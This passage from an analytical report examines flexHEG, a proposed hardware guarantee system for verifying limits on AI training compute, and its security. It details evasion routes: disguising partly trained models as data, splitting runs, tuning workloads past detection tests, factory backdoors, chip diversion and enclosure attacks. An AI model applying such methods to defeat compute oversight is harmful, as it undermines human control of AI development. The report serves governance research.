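Even with accurate data, the guarantee processor might misjudge whether a workload obeys the rules. To enforce a limit on training computation, for example, each device records the FLOP that other devices contributed to the data it holds, and sends this record along with its own results. A developer could try to evade the limit by exporting a partly trained model, then bringing it back disguised as training data for a "new" run.

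Petrie and Aarne would require developers either to get an auditor's approval for large amounts of outside data or to wait before using it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten runs, with nine waits between them totaling 27 months. Petrie and Aarne give 30 months because they count ten restarts.

A developer might also train several specialist networks separately, each below the limit, and combine them afterwards. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues expected this to evade the limit only partly, because smaller networks should perform worse. They suggested that developers report basic facts about their training runs so that a regulator could notice many similar runs happening at once.

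Rules about the type of work are harder to check. For example, software might try to detect reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) by looking for typical patterns in the chips' activity. An overt adversary could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed, accepting some loss of efficiency. A covert adversary would find this riskier, particularly if it didn't know how the test worked. But a test is hard to keep secret from a state, and treaty partners may refuse to accept one they cannot inspect.

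Rechecking old logs would further deter covert adversaries. Inspectors could improve the test and run it again on past activity, so a cheat would have to evade future versions as well as the current one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running locally could do some of the checking and get better at it as AI improves. The logs must remain unaltered, and the specification for the guarantee processor includes enough memory to store several months of them.

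In a more ambitious approach, the developer would declare each operation and the guarantee processor would recompute a random sample. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the processor about 1/192 of the computing power of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If it rechecked one result in 192, an owner who falsified 500 results would have a 93% chance of being caught. These checks would confirm which operations took place, but software would still be needed to determine whether together they amounted to a forbidden kind of training.

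### Backdoors and sabotage

To guard against backdoors added at the factory, Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with detailed scans of randomly selected chips. Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. Its regular structure should make unexpected additions easier to find. It can also be configured in many equivalent ways, so someone planting a backdoor would struggle to predict what each part of the chip will do.

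Scans will not expose a weakness in the published design itself. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that states design the components jointly and justify each choice to one another. Joint design matters most for the enclosure, because physical defences are much less suited to formal verification than code or chip logic.

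If states can't cooperate that closely, two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device if they didn't expect the blocs to collude. The circuit that compares the outputs would need protection that both sides trust, perhaps one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie think the proposal could still be viable if overhead rose from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

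However, if two processors must agree, each bloc can stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. Majority voting among three processors would prevent this, but the blocs would have to find a third supplier that neither bloc expects to side with the other.

Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since each would want to make them as secure as possible. They rule out the same arrangement for guarantee processors because the builder could hide a way to restrict the rival's chips. They think that keeping the builder away from the finished chips would make many backdoors in an enclosure useless. However, a hidden timer could still set off the tamper response and disable the chips.

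Even a guarantee processor built in good faith gives outside attackers a new target, because it has extensive access to the AI chip. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues proposed keeping it as simple as possible and preventing it from communicating with anyone without the owner's permission. Owners could run the devices with no outside connection and bring in only updates and licences. This would block most remote commands, although a malicious update could still get in if enough approvers signed it.

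### Protecting devices before they reach the data centre

States also need to know that factories are building the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie would lock production equipment to that design, send chips to randomly assigned testing facilities and ship them in tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would test about one finished device in 1,000 thoroughly and image some of them in detail. If these tests always recognise an altered device, they have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered devices, but only a 5% chance for a batch of 50.

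Customers would receive devices at random, so an attacker could not buy up the altered ones. This is useful against an owner who wants altered chips for itself, but less so against a spy or saboteur, who would be happy for the chips to end up in other people's data centres.

An attacker could also divert AI chips before anyone fits them with flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues called this a major potential disadvantage of making the guarantee processor a separate chip. They suggest pairing the two cryptographically, so that the AI chip will not work without its own guarantee processor. The pairing would be only as secure as the AI chip's check for that processor, which might be vulnerable to fault injection. Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would make diversion harder, but the processor would be harder to audit and could not be added to existing chips.

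After delivery, an owner could still report working devices as broken and move them elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie would require owners to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Devices could also verify their approximate location and record when they were switched on and off. Owners would have to explain any period when a chip had no power.

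## How secure the authors think flexHEG would be, and what is unsolved

Between August 2024 and April 2025, the people developing flexHEG became less confident that an enclosure could keep a state out. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, the short memo of August 2024, calls it essential that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated tampering, without permanently ruining the chip. The developers hoped that hardware this secure would remove the need for chip registries and even human inspections, and they aimed for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

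In the interim report of the same month, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of flexHEG was feasible, but not that it would withstand attacks by a state. They said it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures, and how much it would cost to defeat each additional device once a method worked. They also described the easier goal of making circumvention too expensive per device to be worthwhile.

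By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", at a per-device cost that was still hard to estimate. They cited no new successful attack to explain the change, and in the same paper they still called it unclear how well the certified IBM and Private Machines devices would resist state-backed attackers, so their new estimate looks like a more pessimistic judgement of much the same evidence.

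In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues still want enclosures that resist highly motivated states, but they accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. They also expect that occasional inspections, which the memo had hoped to avoid, will probably be needed in practice.

They also gave up, at least for early versions, on another part of Dalrymple's original idea, rules that limit future rules. Such limits could stop a later update from forcing chips to report to a government. But engineers would have to define terms like "backdoor" in a formal language, then enforce the definitions with firmware that nobody could update. Petrie and colleagues think the best way to protect owners from this kind of abuse is probably to use flexHEG mainly for verification, with no forced updates.

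### The 2024 self-assessment

The interim report also has the most systematic assessment of the design. Petrie and colleagues compared the design with 18 objectives, nine of which concern security.

| Objective | Assessment in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Only approved updates | Possible with *k*-of-*n* signatures; unusual cases need more analysis |
| Access to the AI chip's data | Instructions and communications likely accessible without trusting the chip; reliability of memory and usage readings unclear |
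| Security against non-invasive attacks | Depends on the implementation; outside testing, formal verification and bug bounties can help find flaws |
| Security against physical tampering | Existing enclosures can likely be adapted; difficulty for states unclear |
| Secure timekeeping | The battery and tamper sensors would also protect the clock |
| Protection of secret data | Battery-backed memory would hold the keys and delete them after tampering |
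| Secure communication between devices | Likely possible to add enough encryption hardware |
| Proof that the device is sound | Potentially possible with FPGAs or open-source processors from different designers |
| No attacks on many devices at once | Standard methods can protect signing keys; tamper sensors should be designed to resist such attacks |

Some of the answers in the table depend on each other. The clock and the keys are only as safe as the enclosure's sensors, so a state that got past the sensors unnoticed could reach both. The last row's comment about tamper sensors is a requirement for future designs, not a finding about this one. Petrie and Aarne expanded the list to 25 requirements in 2025 but did not score a design against them.

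### What counts as secure enough

Petrie and Aarne can't promise a perfect enclosure, so they propose a standard under which the drawbacks of breaking the rules outweigh the benefits "for most actors in most circumstances". The hardware makes cheating technically difficult, while intelligence work, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers make detection more likely.

This standard suits domestic regulation better than a treaty between a few powerful states. A regulator overseeing many companies could reasonably settle for deterring most of them, but if only two states can build the most advanced AI, successful cheating by one could end the agreement. In an agreement based on verification, the deterrent against open cheating would be retaliation, and Aarne and Petrie expect this would probably include other states ceasing to comply.

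Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention in support of their standard. They describe it as an agreement between the Soviet Union and the United States that lacked perfect verification but made secret violations harder through impromptu inspections. Their description fits the history poorly. The convention is a multilateral treaty, in force since 1975, and has no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. American and British teams visited Soviet laboratories in 1991, but only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The case is some evidence that informants are valuable, but it also shows that a state can keep a large violation going for many years.

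How much cheating an agreement can survive also depends on what the cheat stands to gain. In the overview, Petrie and colleagues summarise a simple game-theory model in which an agreement is stable under three conditions:

- Other states detect cheating quickly enough that the cheat has at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race.
- AI development without coordination carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.
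- The participants don't consider winning the race much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power.

By a rough calculation, these figures make cheating and keeping the agreement almost equally valuable. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01. If weak enclosures let a state cheat for longer and raised its chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2. On this view, flexHEG could tolerate some breaches, as long as none gave a state a long head start.

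### One device or 100,000

Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker might need only one device to steal sensitive data, but thousands or millions to escape a licensing scheme. If *F* is the fixed cost of developing an attack and *m* is the marginal cost per device, the total cost of defeating *n* devices is

*F* + *m* × *n*.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that developing the attack costs $100 million.

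| Goal | Total cost if *m* = $1,000 | Total cost if *m* = $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Steal model weights from 1 device | About $100 million | About $100 million |
| Evade a licence on 100,000 devices | $200 million | $5.1 billion |

If the weights are worth $1 billion to the thief, the attack pays in both cases, because the marginal cost hardly matters. If each unlocked chip is worth $30,000 to a state, or $3 billion for all 100,000, evading the licence is very profitable at a marginal cost of $1,000 per device but loses money at $50,000. It breaks even at $29,000. An enclosure that a state can break might therefore still protect a licensing scheme, but nobody can be confident of that while the marginal cost is unknown.

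Self-destruction is a weaker deterrent once a state has left the treaty and its licences have expired, which is the situation that enforcement is supposed to cover. Suppose that *m* is $1,000 and half of all attempts trigger the tamper response and destroy the chip. While the state still has valid licences, it loses a working chip with each failure. After they expire, the locked chips are of little use to it anyway. It could attack all 100,000 for $200 million and gain 50,000 working chips, worth $1.5 billion.

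Time could be a bigger constraint than money. If each device took ten hours, 100 machines running continuously would need about 14 months to process 100,000 chips, and other states could use that time to respond. A firmware flaw that could be exploited on every device would remove most of this delay and bring the marginal cost close to zero.

Petrie's later off-switch design is a way to raise the cost of compromising each additional chip. An attacker normally needs to find only one weak point, but this design would spread thousands of independent licence checks through the chip, and the attacker would have to get around all of them without damaging it. Manufacturers could build the off-switch only into new chips, and it doesn't by itself verify what a chip has computed.

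### The research programme and its schedule

Petrie and Aarne outline a research programme with four main projects. It would cost $10 million to $100 million, and an organisation outside the chip industry could run it.

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 2–4 person-years to study existing processors; 10–40 to design an open-source one |
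| Accurate record of the AI chip's operations | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checking of the rules | 4 person-years for basic rules; 10 or more for complex ones |

That comes to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, and possibly more, before anyone combines the parts into a working system.

The enclosure in this programme would only be tamper-evident, so the budget wouldn't cover the enclosure that treaty enforcement needs. If a promising way to resist open attacks by states emerged, Petrie and Aarne would consider making it a separate project. They suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge whether such resistance is feasible.

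They aimed to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might still use them for AI development after that. But they also estimated that deployment would take two to four years if integration proved straightforward. Even if the programme had started when they published the plan in April 2025, deployment would have begun in April 2027 at the earliest.

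Building flexHEG into the AI chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the process would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* advises buyers to specify security features while a chip is still being designed, since manufacturers must include them before sending the finished design to the factory.

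As of early December 2026, there is no clear public sign that anyone has funded a flexHEG programme on this scale. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on an open-source proof of concept costing less than $5,000 per unit, but they didn't intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that measures power use. In May 2026, ARIA published a call for cybersecurity proposals (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026), but this is not evidence of new money for flexHEG. Large-scale deployment in 2027 now looks very unlikely.

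FlexHEG has to resist the hardware's owner. Some related work has an easier task and a clearer customer, because the owner wants the protection. DoD's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes GUARD, a US Department of Defense project to build a secure graphics processor for use outside data centres. GUARD would combine mature commercial chips with proven protection methods to keep outsiders from interfering with the processor or extracting data.

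*AI Security Priorities* reports that leading firms estimate tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to four years to develop. Counting from the agenda's publication in July 2026, that means early 2028 to mid-2030. The agenda also notes that FIPS 140-3, the current version of the US certification standard, was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind, so even the highest rating would not show that a device could withstand them.

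### Outside assessments

Several outside researchers also doubt that current defences would hold against states. They disagree more about how far verification can rely on people and simpler devices instead.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six layers of verification. One layer uses security features built into AI chips. Another uses external network taps that intercept data moving between chips, and a third uses external sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues class flexHEG as a kind of network tap.

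The authors found plausible solutions to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They list tamper-proof server enclosures as an open problem. The layers that rely on people could be ready soonest, but their effectiveness is uncertain. How well whistleblowing works, for example, depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

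Combining layers helps if they fail independently. If three such layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 88% chance. But the technical layers may share a weakness, since both taps and sensors need protection from the data centre's owner. A state that learned to defeat one kind of enclosure might be able to compromise both.

MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years. It also calls strong, secure flexHEG highly desirable, because governments would not have to decide their policies in advance. It identifies the main difficulties as designing and verifying the processor and making the enclosure tamper-proof.

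*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that complete protection against states is the wrong goal. It recommends settling for tamper evidence, following the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. The agency is a better comparison than the Biological Weapons Convention, though tamper evidence offers little help against an adversary that tampers openly. The paper also considers a compromised supply chain a more serious threat than laboratory attacks on chips. A backdoor added at the factory could spread through an entire production run at almost no extra cost per device.

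Cankaya and colleagues propose recording the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, so that states don't need a processor they all trust. They would still need recording equipment that its host can't secretly alter. The paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens (small pieces of text) per second would send out about 40 GB/s. That is less than a twentieth of what a single H100 can exchange with other chips over NVLink, so the volume of data looks manageable. At full scale, Cankaya and colleagues expect the main technical challenge to be physical security and testing by outside attackers.

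*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more favourable to flexHEG and treats it as one of a range of hardware controls that developers can introduce in stages. Confidential computing could already support rules for smaller models, but the largest models need AI chips that are part of the protected system.

In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues address the objections that flexHEG would arrive too late or be unnecessary. They accept that either could be right, and that simpler methods may suffice if the main states trust one another enough. They argue that the research is still worth doing because partial success would be useful. Less secure versions could support domestic regulation, and a small number of trusted devices could test AI models and produce results that other states would accept.

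They also describe deploying flexHEG gradually, beginning with confidential computing, locks, seals and cameras. Data-centre operators would find the major flaws through ordinary use before any treaty depended on the system. If governments needed an agreement sooner, they could use the imperfect version temporarily while experts from each side reviewed the design and took sample devices apart.

This would expose many ordinary faults, but it might not reveal whether a state could break the enclosure. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues listed how to assess a finished device convincingly as an open research problem. A state that found a way in would have good reason to keep it secret, so several years without a known break would give its rivals only limited reassurance.
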